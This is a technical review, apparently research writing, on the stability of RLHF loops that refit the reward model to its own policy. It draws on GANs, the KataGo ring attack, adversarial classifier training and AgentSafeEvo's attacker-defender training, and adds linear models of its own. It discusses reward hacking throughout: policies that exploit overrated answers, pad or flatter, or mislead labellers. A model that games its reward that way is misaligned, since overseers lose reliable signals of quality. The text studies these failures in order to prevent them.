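An agent trained by self-play can also lose skills it once had. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training against its latest copy. If the copy mostly plays rock, the agent learns to play paper. The next copy plays paper, so the agent learns scissors, and it is no longer penalised for losing to rock because no opponent plays rock. A round later, it learns to play rock again. Every version beats the one before, so a rating based only on those games would rise for ever. This can happen in any game with cycles, where strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

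KataGo seems more likely to have never learned to defend against ring attacks than to have forgotten how. Wang and colleagues found that a ring attack on the 2022 network also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training. But it worked poorly against a much earlier version, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that how common such cycles are in real games depends on the level of play. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. There is little cycling at either end, because very bad strategies lose to almost everything and the best strategies beat almost everything. In between, many strategies of similar strength beat one another in circles.

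To measure the width, they sampled about 1,000 agents per game, mostly search programs of varying depth. They computed an equilibrium mixture over all the agents and put those it used in a top group, then removed that group and repeated the calculation on the rest. A large group means that many styles of play counter one another at that level. In all nine real games they tested, the groups were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the top, though they used a 3×3 board for Go. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in real-world chess, based on counting the three-strategy cycles that pass through each strategy.

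Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated a learner that keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces the oldest with the weakest one that beats the group on average. With few strategies, the learner cycled in every real game. Above a critical number, it reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment, which supports training against a stored population of opponents.

The ring attack shows that a very strong program can still be part of a cycle, although their measurements might suggest otherwise. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best human players, and amateurs beat the adversary. This is consistent with the sampled data, because the sample contained ordinary search programs that nobody had trained to exploit a particular opponent. A policy trained against a reward model is a targeted search of that kind, so the decline in cycling among the strongest sampled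 agents is only weak evidence that a refit loop will stop cycling.

### A classifier that reverses itself every round

KataGo's training window kept all the old attacks. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) analyse a defender that trains only on the latest attack. The defender is a linear classifier that sorts points into two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of a weighted sum of their features. In each round, an attacker shifts every feature by up to ε to increase the classifier's loss, and the classifier then fits the shifted data completely.

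Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the first class and −0.01 in the second, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε = 0.02. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker then shifts the first class down by 0.02, to an average of −0.01, and the classifier's new weight is negative. The attacker now does better by shifting the first class up from its original average, to 0.03, and the weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on such a weak feature can never keep its sign from one round to the next. With enough weak features and strong enough regularisation, the classifier as a whole never converges.

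An equilibrium does exist, and its classifier is always the same one, which ignores the weak features. In equilibrium, the attacker shifts each weak feature by exactly 0.01, so that the feature carries no information. But when the classifier gives a feature zero weight, the attacker has no reason to prefer a shift of 0.01 to any other, and its best response to any nonzero weight is to shift the feature by more than 0.01. Alternating best responses therefore miss the equilibrium, as they do in the xy game.

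In a simulation with 2,000 features and these same numbers, the alternating classifier got every unperturbed test point right, but none of its correct answers were certain to survive an attack. A classifier trained with a formula that updates the attacker's best response as the weights change scored 70% on both measures, the most that the one reliable feature allows.

Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With one gradient step per round, the alternating method was about as robust as the one that used the formula. A second step per round lowered its accuracy under attack by about 10 percentage points, and a third by almost 20. This is a concern for refit loops, which usually train the reward model to completion in each round. The proof covers only linear classifiers with independent features and an attacker that always makes the largest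 shift.

### Attackers and defenders that train together

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models by training two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model against each other. The attacker writes tasks that contain malicious content, and the defender tries to complete the legitimate part safely while using tools. Both models update in every training iteration, so the schedule is closer to a GAN's than to a refit loop's.

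To look for instability, they saved both models at several stages and tested every attacker against every defender on 100 held-out starting points. Later attackers succeeded more often against every defender, and later defenders resisted every attacker more often. In a cycle, some later defender would instead do worse against an old attack. The attack success rate against the original defender rose from 56% for the first attacker to 93% for the last. The last attacker's success rate fell from 93% against the original defender to 50% against the final one.

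The starting pair and the final pair were therefore almost evenly matched, at 56% and 50%, although each side had improved greatly against fixed opponents. A developer who saw only the current attacker's success rate against the current defender would conclude that little had changed. Testing saved models from different stages against each other shows whether a flat curve comes from steady progress or a cycle, and developers could do the same with the saved policies and reward models of a refit loop. Testing only a few stages can still miss a short cycle between them.

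### When the rules don't settle the score

In Go, the rules determine the winner of every game without error, so every defence against the ring attack trained on correct results. Exploits still persisted through nine rounds. A reward model has to estimate what people want from a limited number of comparisons, and people make mistakes. If a policy learns to write answers that also mislead the labellers, refitting would reinforce the exploit, which can't happen when the rules determine the label.

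Even in Go, the training score differed slightly from the rules, and an adversary exploited the difference. Training games stopped at a move limit, and KataGo's code scored the unfinished board. One adversary learned to prolong games until they hit the limit, and Tseng and colleagues worried that it would win positions it would have lost if play had continued. When they began counting such games as losses, the share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%, and a heavier penalty brought it to zero. They could do this because they knew exactly where the training score departed from the rules, and developers of a reward model rarely have that knowledge in advance.

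Other differences make Go the harder case. The adversaries had no equivalent of the KL penalty and were free to play absurd moves that lose to amateurs. They also trained for hundreds of GPU-days solely to beat one opponent. In Go, however, the attack took more resources than the defence in each round, whereas in a refit loop the optimisation runs automatically and the defence needs new human judgements. Developers may therefore run out of labels long before the policy stops finding exploits.

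## Experiments on reward models refit to their own policy

Researchers have refit reward models to their own policies since the early days of RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of short video clips. They normally kept collecting comparisons while the agent learned. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the agents did badly, because the reward model had learned only part of what people wanted. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

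Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model and policy of a language-model assistant about once a week. According to Wolf and colleagues, every new policy started from the same supervised model, and the team refit because reward models were unreliable for high-scoring answers, where they had little data.

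Both projects looked at whether refitting helps, not at whether repeated refitting converges. Wolf and colleagues point out that refitting could remove overoptimisation, only postpone it, or bring it back in a different form each round. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of which outcome occurs.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

The policy has 410 million parameters, most of the reward models have 70 million, and the gold reward has 7 billion. Each round adds labelled answer pairs for 1,000 instructions, and each new reward model starts from the same pretrained network. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of each method with eight random seeds, except for one configuration with four seeds. Every 300 policy steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the reward model and the gold reward.

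In the first round, quality collapsed and the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural). The KL penalty could do little to prevent this, because at λ = 0.0001 a divergence of 200 nats lowers the policy's reward by only 0.02 points.

When Wolf and colleagues kept all the comparisons and restarted the policy from π₀ each time, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. The policy also reached a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. These improvements got smaller, and for most methods they had nearly stopped after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration.

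A converging loop would produce a narrowing gap like this, but in principle so could a loop that keeps replacing one fairly accurate reward model with a different one. The gap shows how well the reward model scores the current policy's answers, but not how much the reward model has changed since the previous round, which is what matters for reaching a stable point.

The average scores could also agree while the two models disagree about the best answers, which have the most influence on the policy. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of scores. They rescaled both sets of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy,

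MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(r, g)],

where r and r′ are scores from the reward model, g and g′ are scores from the gold reward, and k is close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two distributions match, the result is zero. In every round, the discrepancy rose again once the policy had moved past the kind of answers that the reward model had trained on. It rose fastest in the first round.

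This measure ignores which answer received which score, so a reward model that ranked every answer in exactly the wrong order would have a discrepancy of zero if the gold scores were spread symmetrically around their mean. In the experiment, reward models trained on only the latest comparisons had a consistently low discrepancy in the fourth round, yet their policies had lower gold scores than those of reward models trained on all the comparisons.

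### Keeping data and carrying over policies

Wolf and colleagues tried training each new reward model on only the latest comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on an equal sample from each round that kept the total constant. Using all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence. The other two methods still avoided the first round's collapse and kept the gold score positive at high KL divergence.

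Wolf and colleagues' reward models showed no reversal in quality when trained on only the latest comparisons. This is surprising because Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier, which also trained on only the latest attack, reversed part of itself every round. One possible reason is that each reward model started from the same pretrained language model, so the latest data only adjusted a scorer that already encoded some information about what a good answer looks like, whereas the linear classifier learned only from the shifted data.

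Combining old reward models worked less well than combining old data. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their weights, did about as well as using the newest one. But with 160 million parameters per reward model, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close, by the fourth round, to the results of keeping all the data.

The policy's starting point made the biggest difference. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with a mean gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues used the equal-sample method for the data in both cases, and a policy that restarted from π₀ improved every round, so carrying over the policy caused the failure.

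They attribute it to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers became less varied with prolonged training. A policy that gives nearly the same answer every time rarely produces a better one, so a more accurate reward model has little to reinforce. The labels probably get worse too, because near-identical answers give the reward model little to compare, as in the Dirac-GAN. The KL penalty doesn't pull the policy back either, because each round it measures distance from that round's starting policy.

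They also tried a compromise, in which each round starts from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. Results improved on average from round to round, and improved more with larger reward models, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

Wolf and colleagues also argue that the sensitivity bound generally fails in a refit loop, but they don't measure the sensitivity. Their restarted runs look more stable than we would expect from this argument, but four rounds are too few to tell convergence from slow drift.

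### The missing term in the policy's gradient

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that standard refitting can go wrong because the policy ignores its own effect on the next reward model. They model the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other then responds. The policy, with parameters θ, goes first. The reward model responds with φ*(θ), the parameters that best fit the data from that policy. If J is the policy's usual payoff, its score minus the KL penalty, then its payoff after the refit is

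F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

By the chain rule, the gradient of F has two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

Standard training uses only the first part, because it treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second part the steering term. Unrolled GANs add a similar term to the generator's gradient, but it accounts for only a few discriminator steps, whereas this formula assumes a complete refit.

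The steering term is equivalent to a bonus or deduction for each answer. The influence function I(x, y) measures how the best-fitting parameters would move if the answer y counted slightly more in the reward model's training:

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x, y),

where ℓ is the loss on that answer and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Let ḡ be the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to its parameters, averaged over the policy's answers. Following the full gradient is then the same as training the policy, with the usual KL penalty, on

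r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y).

An answer gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise the scores of the policy's answers overall, and a deduction if training on it would lower them. Answers that the reward model overrates typically get a deduction, because refitting lowers their scores.

This full objective is exactly the right one in a simple case. Suppose the reward model fits true quality U by squared error, with no penalty on its weights, and includes a freely adjustable constant. At the best fit, its average error must be zero, since otherwise changing the constant would reduce the loss. The training data are the policy's own answers, so their average score equals their average true quality, whatever the policy is. A policy that fully accounted for the refit would therefore maximise true quality minus the KL penalty. The argument doesn't carry over directly to Bradley-Terry comparisons,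 which leave the constant undetermined, though Gauthier and colleagues do extend the steering term itself to comparisons.

They use the term alignment collapse for what happens when training omits the steering term. The policy moves to answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors.

### A loop that settles in the wrong place

Gauthier and colleagues prove that this can happen in a loop simple enough to solve. The policy outputs a vector y, and the reward model scores it as w·y. If the policy pays a cost of (λ/2)‖y‖² for moving away from zero, its best response is y = w/λ. The reward model then takes one gradient step towards the true quality of that output:

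w ← w + η(U(y) − w·y)y,

where η is the learning rate. (Their version also shrinks w very slightly in each round.) The output y always points in the same direction as w, so the update only changes the length of w. The policy therefore never produces anything off this line, and the reward model never gets data about other directions.

They prove that the loop converges if η is small enough, but to an output beyond the best point on the line. If the starting direction is random, the true optimum is almost never on the line.

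The update for the length r of the output is

r ← r[1 + (η/λ)U(r) − ηr²],

so the loop stops where U(r) = λr². The reward model's score w·y is also λr², so it rates the final output exactly right. The gap between the reward model's score and true quality is zero, even though the policy is in the wrong place. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment the gold score itself also rose, which is better evidence than the narrowing gap.

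We can use the constants from one of Gauthier and colleagues' simulations to calculate how much quality is lost. True quality is 10 exp(−0.3‖y − y*‖²), where the optimum y* is 2 in three of the 50 dimensions and 0 in the rest, and λ is 0.2. The reward model starts with a weight of 1 in the three useful dimensions, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in all 50. For a typical draw of the noise, the best output on the line has a quality of about 6.0, but the loop settles at a length of about 4.4, where quality is 3.9.

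The loop also settles only if η is small. With these constants, each round multiplies a small error in the length by about 1 − 100η near the stopping point. The length therefore settles smoothly when η is below 0.01, overshoots but still settles when η is between 0.01 and 0.02, and doesn't settle when η is above 0.02. At η = 0.025, for example, it keeps swinging between about 3.4 and 4.9. Refitting the reward model completely to the latest output requires η = 1/r², or about 0.05 near the stopping point. Starting from a length of 4, complete refits give lengths of 6.2, 0.3 and 7.5, and the swings keep growing.

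Gauthier and colleagues study only the convergent case, and their simulation uses the equivalent of η = 0.01 with a single small policy step per round. But the same loop can drift to a poor stable point or cycle, depending only on how far the reward model moves in each round. The reward model here is very simple and trains on one output at a time, so the thresholds don't apply to real systems.

### Drift in a ten-dimensional simulation

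The reward model in their main simulation is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The policy outputs points in ten dimensions, and true quality has a single sharp peak. In each of the 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 steps, and then the reward model is updated on the 50 most recent outputs, five of which are new.

The standard policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away from it. Gauthier and colleagues compared it with a policy that also had an approximate steering term. They replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix and the average gradient ḡ with the gradient for the individual answer, which simplifies the term to

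−(r(y) − U(y))‖∇r(y)‖².

The correction lowers the reward for an overrated answer, and lowers it more if the answer's score is sensitive to the reward model's parameters. With it, the policy converged to the peak, and results over five seeds were similar. The simulation is evidence that the missing term causes the drift, but developers could not use this method because the formula contains U, the true quality that the reward model is supposed to estimate.

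Gauthier and colleagues also varied the standard loop to find out when the drift occurs. A reward model with 256 units per layer largely eliminated it. Increasing the stock of recent outputs from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help, but keeping the entire history let the standard policy come close to the peak. So in this setting the drift depended on a reward model too small to represent true quality and on discarding old data. The finding about old data agrees with Wolf and colleagues' results. People's preferences are probably too complex for any reward model to represent fully, so a real loop may be more like the one with the small reward model.

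The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, but in the simulation the loss had a direction of negative curvature at all 81 points checked. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one that used the Hessian, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 would mean identical directions). The approximation was therefore reasonable here, although the theorem didn't apply.

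### The language-model test

Gauthier and colleagues also tested the correction on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. In each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight short answers to one prompt and trained on the answer with the highest score. The reward model then trained on a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of the starting model. Only the reward model's final layer was trainable. Both models updated their weights every four steps, or 125 times each.

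The experiments compared standard training with two versions of the correction. One uses the simulated labeller's true preferences to calculate how much the reward model overrates each candidate. The other estimates this from how the reward model's scores changed at its last update. If an answer's score has just fallen, this version lowers it further, on the assumption that the score is still too high. Another language model then judged the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions.

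| Correction, compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated from the last update | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result is stronger, but developers could not easily reproduce it with real people. Someone would have to judge all eight candidates for every prompt, and developers could then simply train on the answer people liked best.

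The second version needs no extra labels. It correctly estimated whether an answer was overrated or underrated about 93% of the time, but its advantage is small. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, and the two-sided value would be 0.057. The two policies tied on 46% of the questions. The results come from a single training run per method, so the variation in win rates between runs is unknown.

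Another limitation is that the simulated labeller is a frozen copy of the starting model and prefers answers to which that model assigns a high probability. The first correction uses these preferences directly, so it also encourages the policy to stay close to the starting model. That, rather than steering, could explain part of its advantage on TruthfulQA. The reported comparisons don't include the starting model, only the three trained policies, so they can't separate the two explanations. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

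Gauthier and colleagues describe this test as a proof of concept. It gives some evidence that accounting for the next refit improves a policy, but it doesn't show whether the standard loop would have drifted, settled or cycled if training had continued.

### Adversarial imitation learning

A separate line of research updates the reward model many times during a single training run. It began in robotics and simulated control with adversarial imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's demonstrations and not from comparisons. The reward model learns to score the expert's behaviour above the policy's, and the policy learns to raise its own score. In the version that Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, take as their starting point, the reward model r raises and the policy π lowers

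E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, which rewards it for varied behaviour. Apart from the entropy, the objective is linear in the rewards and linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. It is therefore a larger version of the xy game, with some damping on the policy's side.

Citing earlier research, Chen and colleagues start from the premise that adversarial methods are unstable because they rely on brittle approximations and are sensitive to training settings. They report that their own method trains more stably than existing ones on simulated robots, but instability here means erratic training, which could have several causes besides cycling.

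Chen and colleagues limit how far the reward model can move in each update. If the policy always responds optimally to the current reward model, the two-player game reduces to maximising a single function of the reward model's parameters, the likelihood of the expert's behaviour under that policy. They derive a lower bound on this likelihood that holds near the current parameters, and they choose each update so that the likelihood is guaranteed to rise. This rules out cycles, because returning to an earlier reward model would require the likelihood to fall.

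The guarantee assumes that the program computes the optimal policy exactly. The practical algorithm approximates it and adapts the size of the reward updates, so the proof no longer strictly applies. The result is also hard to transfer to a refit loop. The expert's demonstrations never change, so the likelihood is the same function throughout training, whereas a refit loop collects new labels on new answers in each round, which changes the reward model's loss.

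Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the adversarial approach to language models that reason step by step. A reward model trained only to tell expert reasoning from the policy's would learn to recognise the expert's style, so they also count the policy's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's answer. The bad examples are policy reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with errors inserted. The reward model trains alone for 250 steps, then alternates training with the policy.

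Their results depended heavily on how often the reward model scored the text. A 7-billion-parameter policy solved 85.8% of school mathematics problems when the reward model scored only the end of the reasoning, 78.8% when it scored every fifteenth token, and 38.4% when it scored every token. Ordinary training on the expert's reasoning gave 70.1%. Scoring only the end was best in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. Fanconi and colleagues say that frequent scores are harder to optimise against reliably. Scoring every token also gives the policy many more errors to exploit, which may be part of the reason. But we can't tell from a low final score whether the policy collapsed once or kept circling.

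### A reward model that stays accurate

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares a frozen reward model with one that trains alongside the policy. The policies are language models with about a billion parameters that solve mathematics problems. The reward model takes the problem, the correct final answer and the policy's solution as input, and estimates whether the solution is right.

After each policy update, the reward model trains on pairs of solutions with the Bradley-Terry loss. The better solution in each pair comes from the policy, and an automatic checker has confirmed its answer. A language model alters this solution to reach a wrong answer, which gives the worse one. The checker suits this role because the solutions it accepts are rarely wrong. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 it accepted were right (96%), though it recognised only 345 of the 549 correct solutions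 (63%).

With the frozen reward model, one policy's accuracy on 500 competition problems began to collapse around step 120 while its training reward rose to nearly 1, which is ordinary overoptimisation. The policy solved 54.6% of those problems before training and 29.7% by the end. Hong and colleagues report that average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 16 percentage points, from 54.9% to 38.9%. However, the five scores they list for the frozen reward model average 29.2%, so the fall was probably about 26 points.

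With the updated reward model, the policy's training reward stayed at around 0.5 and its final accuracy on the competition problems was 58.1%. Hong and colleagues also tested the reward model on a fixed benchmark throughout training. Its accuracy stayed at about 89.7%, varying by less than half a percentage point.

This is good evidence that frequent updates needn't destabilise a reward model, at least over the roughly 200 policy steps of this experiment. But the fixed benchmark doesn't contain the current policy's answers. The reward model could be wrong about different answers at different times while its overall accuracy stayed the same.

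The labels also make this an easier case than a refit loop for human preferences. A wrong answer that the reward model scores highly still fails the checker, and the policy can't influence the checker's rules. The wrong solutions in the training pairs come from the altering step, so the policy's own successful exploits never enter the data as bad examples. The data therefore shift less with the policy than in a standard refit loop, which probably helps stability. The policy trained with the updated reward model was only slightly more accurate on average than one trained directly on the checker's verdicts (58.0% against 57.5%).

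### Whether anyone has observed a cycle

The studies that tracked a loop over time found a plateau, a drift or a collapse without recovery. None of the results described here demonstrates a cycle, in which a reward model and its policy return to an earlier state and repeat the same path.

| Experiment | Reward model updates in one run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, policy restarted each round | 4 full refits | Shrinking gains, with a plateau after about three rounds |
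| Wolf and colleagues, policy carried over | 4 full refits | Collapse without recovery |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ten dimensions | 4,000 rounds of small updates | Drift away from the optimum |
| Hong and colleagues | About 200 small updates | Stable reward model and improving policy |

Gauthier and colleagues come closest to describing a cycle. They suggest, in an informal argument, that by the time the reward model corrects its error in one region, the policy has moved to another region that the reward model also overrates, and that this repeats. This would be the refit loop's version of mode hopping, but they don't show it happening. In a two-dimensional plot of the policy's path through their ten-dimensional simulation, the policy appeared to oscillate, but they note that true quality did not. Since a policy could circle among outputs of equal quality, the lack of oscillation in true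 quality doesn't settle whether the policy was cycling.

The experiments with full refits are too short to reveal most cycles. Wolf and colleagues' restarted policies improved from round to round, so they weren't alternating between good and bad rounds. Four rounds are too few to show a longer cycle, and averaging over seeds would flatten any cycles that were out of step. The simulation with 4,000 rounds is long enough, but its reward model changes only slightly in each round, and in the simple linear loop, small updates can settle where large ones do not.

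A gold score could also fail to show a cycle. Suppose a policy learned to write overlong answers in one round and flattering ones in the next, then went back to overlong answers once the reward model had stopped favouring flattery. If both kinds of answer were equally bad, the gold score would stay flat, like the scores after Wolf and colleagues' third round. Testing every saved policy against every saved reward model, as in AgentSafeEvo, would reveal the cycle, because an old reward model would again overrate the latest policy's answers.

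Longer experiments of this kind would need no human labels and not much compute. Four rounds took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours per seed on one Nvidia A100 GPU, plus about 18 hours to score the results with the gold reward. At that rate, twenty rounds would take about eleven days per seed, or somewhat longer if each reward model trained on all the comparisons so far.

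## How far a refit loop resembles a GAN

Experiments on refit loops have not shown a cycle, but most were too short to reveal one. Whether longer ones would find cycles like those of GANs depends on how many of the features that make GANs cycle are also present in a refit loop.

| | GAN | Refit loop |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Generator and discriminator | Policy and reward model |
| Payoffs | The discriminator gains by telling generated samples from real ones, and the generator gains when it fails | The reward model gains by predicting people's judgements, and the policy gains from high scores, minus the KL penalty |
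| What ties the evaluator to the truth | A fixed collection of real examples | New human judgements of the policy's answers |
| Training per round | Usually one or a few gradient steps on each side | Thousands of steps for the policy, and training to completion for the reward model |
| Outputs | Usually continuous, such as pixel values | Discrete tokens |

### What each evaluator learns

A reward model is trained to predict judgements, not to defeat the policy, so the two payoffs don't sum to zero. The loop therefore lacks the conserved quantity behind recurrence in zero-sum games, and there is no reason to expect exact recurrence. Limit cycles are still possible, because general-sum games can have them too.

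Developers can make the game more adversarial on purpose. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to score the policy low relative to a fixed reference policy, while still fitting a preference dataset well. Ordinary reward model training has no term that pushes the policy's score down. The added term protects against reward hacking, but it also lowers the policy's score for reasons unrelated to quality, as a discriminator does.

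The two evaluators also have different training targets. A discriminator's best output for a sample depends on how often the generator produces that sample, so its target changes whenever the generator does. The same is true of text. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that when a discriminator is trained to tell a teacher model's answers from a student's, its reward depends explicitly on which student answers it was trained against.

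A reward model's target can stay the same while the policy changes. If people choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, the best-fitting difference in Bradley-Terry scores is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, however often the policy produces either answer. A sufficiently flexible reward model with comparisons covering every answer would therefore learn the same scores in each round, and the loop would settle after one refit. The policy can shift the reward model only because real reward models have limited capacity and their data leave out many answers.

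A finite optimum also helps stability. Mescheder and colleagues point out that the discriminator in the Dirac-GAN has no best slope unless the generator is already on the data, because a steeper slope always separates the two points better. In a reward model, the best score difference between two answers is finite when labellers disagree about them. If every labeller picks the same answer, the best difference is infinite, and only regularisation or a limit on training keeps the learned difference finite.

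### A linear model of refitting

We can illustrate how a reward model's limits might make a loop cycle with a linear model. It doesn't come from a published study, and its constants are round numbers, not estimates from a real system. Let w be the amount by which the reward model overrates an exploit, such as padding answers to make them longer, and let θ be how far the policy has drifted towards that exploit. If w is negative, the reward model underrates long answers, and if θ is negative, the policy's answers are too short. The two change according to

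dw/dt = −a·w − c·θ and dθ/dt = −b·θ + d·w.

Here a is how strongly regularisation and the rest of the training data pull the reward model's error back to zero, b is how strongly the KL penalty pulls the policy back, c is how strongly labels on padded answers correct the reward model's error, and d is how strongly the policy follows that error. It is reasonable to treat the KL penalty's pull as proportional to the policy's drift. Gauthier and colleagues show that if a policy outputs a vector with a small, fixed amount of Gaussian noise, and the reference policy is a standard Gaussian centred on zero, then the KL divergence is half the squared length of the policy's average output, plus a constant.

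Suppose a = b = 1, c = d = 2, and developers train each side to completion in turn. The reward model ends at w = −2θ and the policy then ends at θ = 2w, so each round multiplies the drift by −4. A drift of 1 becomes −4, then 16, then −64. In the example, the policy pads its answers and labellers mark them down. The refitted reward model then penalises length so heavily that the next policy's answers are far too short, and the next refit overshoots the other way. The length of real answers is bounded, so the drift in a real loop would probably swing between two extremes instead of growing without limit.

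Small steps give a different outcome. If both sides take simultaneous steps of 0.2, w becomes 0.8w − 0.4θ and θ becomes 0.8θ + 0.4w. The distance from w = θ = 0 shrinks by a factor of √0.8, or about 0.894, per step, so about a tenth of it is left after 20 steps. In continuous time, the damping rate is 1 and the rotation rate is 2, so the step-size limit from Mescheder and colleagues is 2/(1 + 4) = 0.4, and any smaller step converges. The payoffs and the equilibrium are unchanged, so the different outcome comes only from how far each side trains before the other responds.

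The model omits a drawback of small steps: the evaluator can fall behind. Fanconi and colleagues note that a single discriminator update per policy step leaves the discriminator under-trained, which makes its reward noisy and easier to exploit.

### Overcorrection and reinforcement

So far, c has been positive, because labellers marked padded answers down. Suppose instead that they tend to prefer padded answers, so c = −2. Adding the two equations gives

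d(w + θ)/dt = w + θ,

so the sum grows exponentially. A step of size h multiplies it by 1 + h, which is above 1 for every step size.

| Size of each update | Labels correct the exploit (c = 2) | Labels reward the exploit (c = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete refits | Drift multiplied by −4 per round | Drift multiplied by 4 per round |
| Steps of 0.2 | Shrinks by a factor of 0.894 per step | Grows by a factor of 1.2 per step |
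| Steps of 0.01 | Shrinks by a factor of 0.990 per step | Grows by a factor of 1.01 per step |

When labels rate the exploit low, the loop fails because refitting moves the reward model in the right direction but too far, and smaller updates fix this. When labels rate the exploit high, refitting reinforces it. Smaller updates then only delay the failure, and developers need judgements that rate the exploit low.

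Reinforcement can happen even with accurate judgements if the reward model is too simple. In the linear loop where Gauthier and colleagues proved that the policy drifts to a poor stable point, the reward model's weight vector can change in length but not direction. If an output is better than its score, the next update raises the reward for its useless components along with its useful ones. A more capable reward model, trained on varied enough outputs, could separate the two.

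A stronger KL penalty also stabilizes the linear model under reinforcement, but only when b is above 4, and a policy constrained that much gains less from training. Some drift would also remain if the reward model had a constant source of error e, which adds e to dw/dt. With b = 5, the drift settles at 0.4e if labels have no effect on the exploit, at 0.22e if they correct it, and at 2e if they reward it. The loop is stable in all three cases, but reinforcement makes the drift five times as large as it would be without refitting.

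*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds a related problem in generative models retrained on outputs that people have selected. Without reference data, the retraining process converges and a measure of expected reward rises steadily, but bounded errors in the reward make the process unstable. Adding reference data makes it stable. A steadily rising reward therefore isn't evidence that a loop can tolerate mistakes in its labels.

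Reinforcement has also appeared in language models that supply their own training signal. *Co-RL* (2026) examines TTRL, a method that trains a model towards the majority answer among its own attempts. Training increasingly reinforced wrong majority answers, so the labels became less accurate and performance collapsed late in training. When two different language models supervised each other instead, the labels stayed accurate, and both models scored about 22 percentage points higher than with TTRL on 500 competition mathematics problems. Although the labels came from models rather than people, the remedy was better labels, as the linear model would suggest.

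The pattern across rounds could help developers tell overcorrection from reinforcement. In the linear model with complete refits, overcorrection reverses the drift every round, while reinforcement keeps it going in the same direction. But if the labellers are fooled, the drift won't show up in their judgements. Detecting it would take a more reliable check, such as review by experts with more time per answer.

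### The round-to-round factor and ρ

The factor of 4 is the ratio ρ from the theory of retraining. In the linear model, the reward model's loss is w²/2 + 2θw, with curvature γ = 1. The gradient of this loss is w + 2θ, which changes by 2 per unit change in the data, so β = 2. A fully trained policy moves by 2 per unit change in w, so ε = 2 and ρ = εβ/γ = 4. With c = −2, ρ is also 4, because it depends only on the size of the factor, not its sign, so it can't distinguish overcorrection from reinforcement.

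This helps to explain a surprising result about small steps. Perdomo and colleagues also analyse a version of retraining that takes one gradient step of size η after each deployment. Gentler retraining might seem to need a weaker condition, but theirs is stricter:

ε < γ / [(β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)].

With β = 2 and γ = 1, their guarantee requires ε below 1/2 for complete retraining and below 1/3 for gradient steps. The linear model is far outside both limits. The loop still converges for η below 0.4 if the policy trains fully and the reward model takes one gradient step per round, because each round then multiplies w by 1 − 5η. With c = −2, the factor is 1 + 3η, and the loop diverges. A guarantee based only on ε, β and γ must hold for both signs of c, so it can't extend past ρ = 1. A refit loop with ρ above 1 may still converge with small updates if refitting corrects the policy's exploits.

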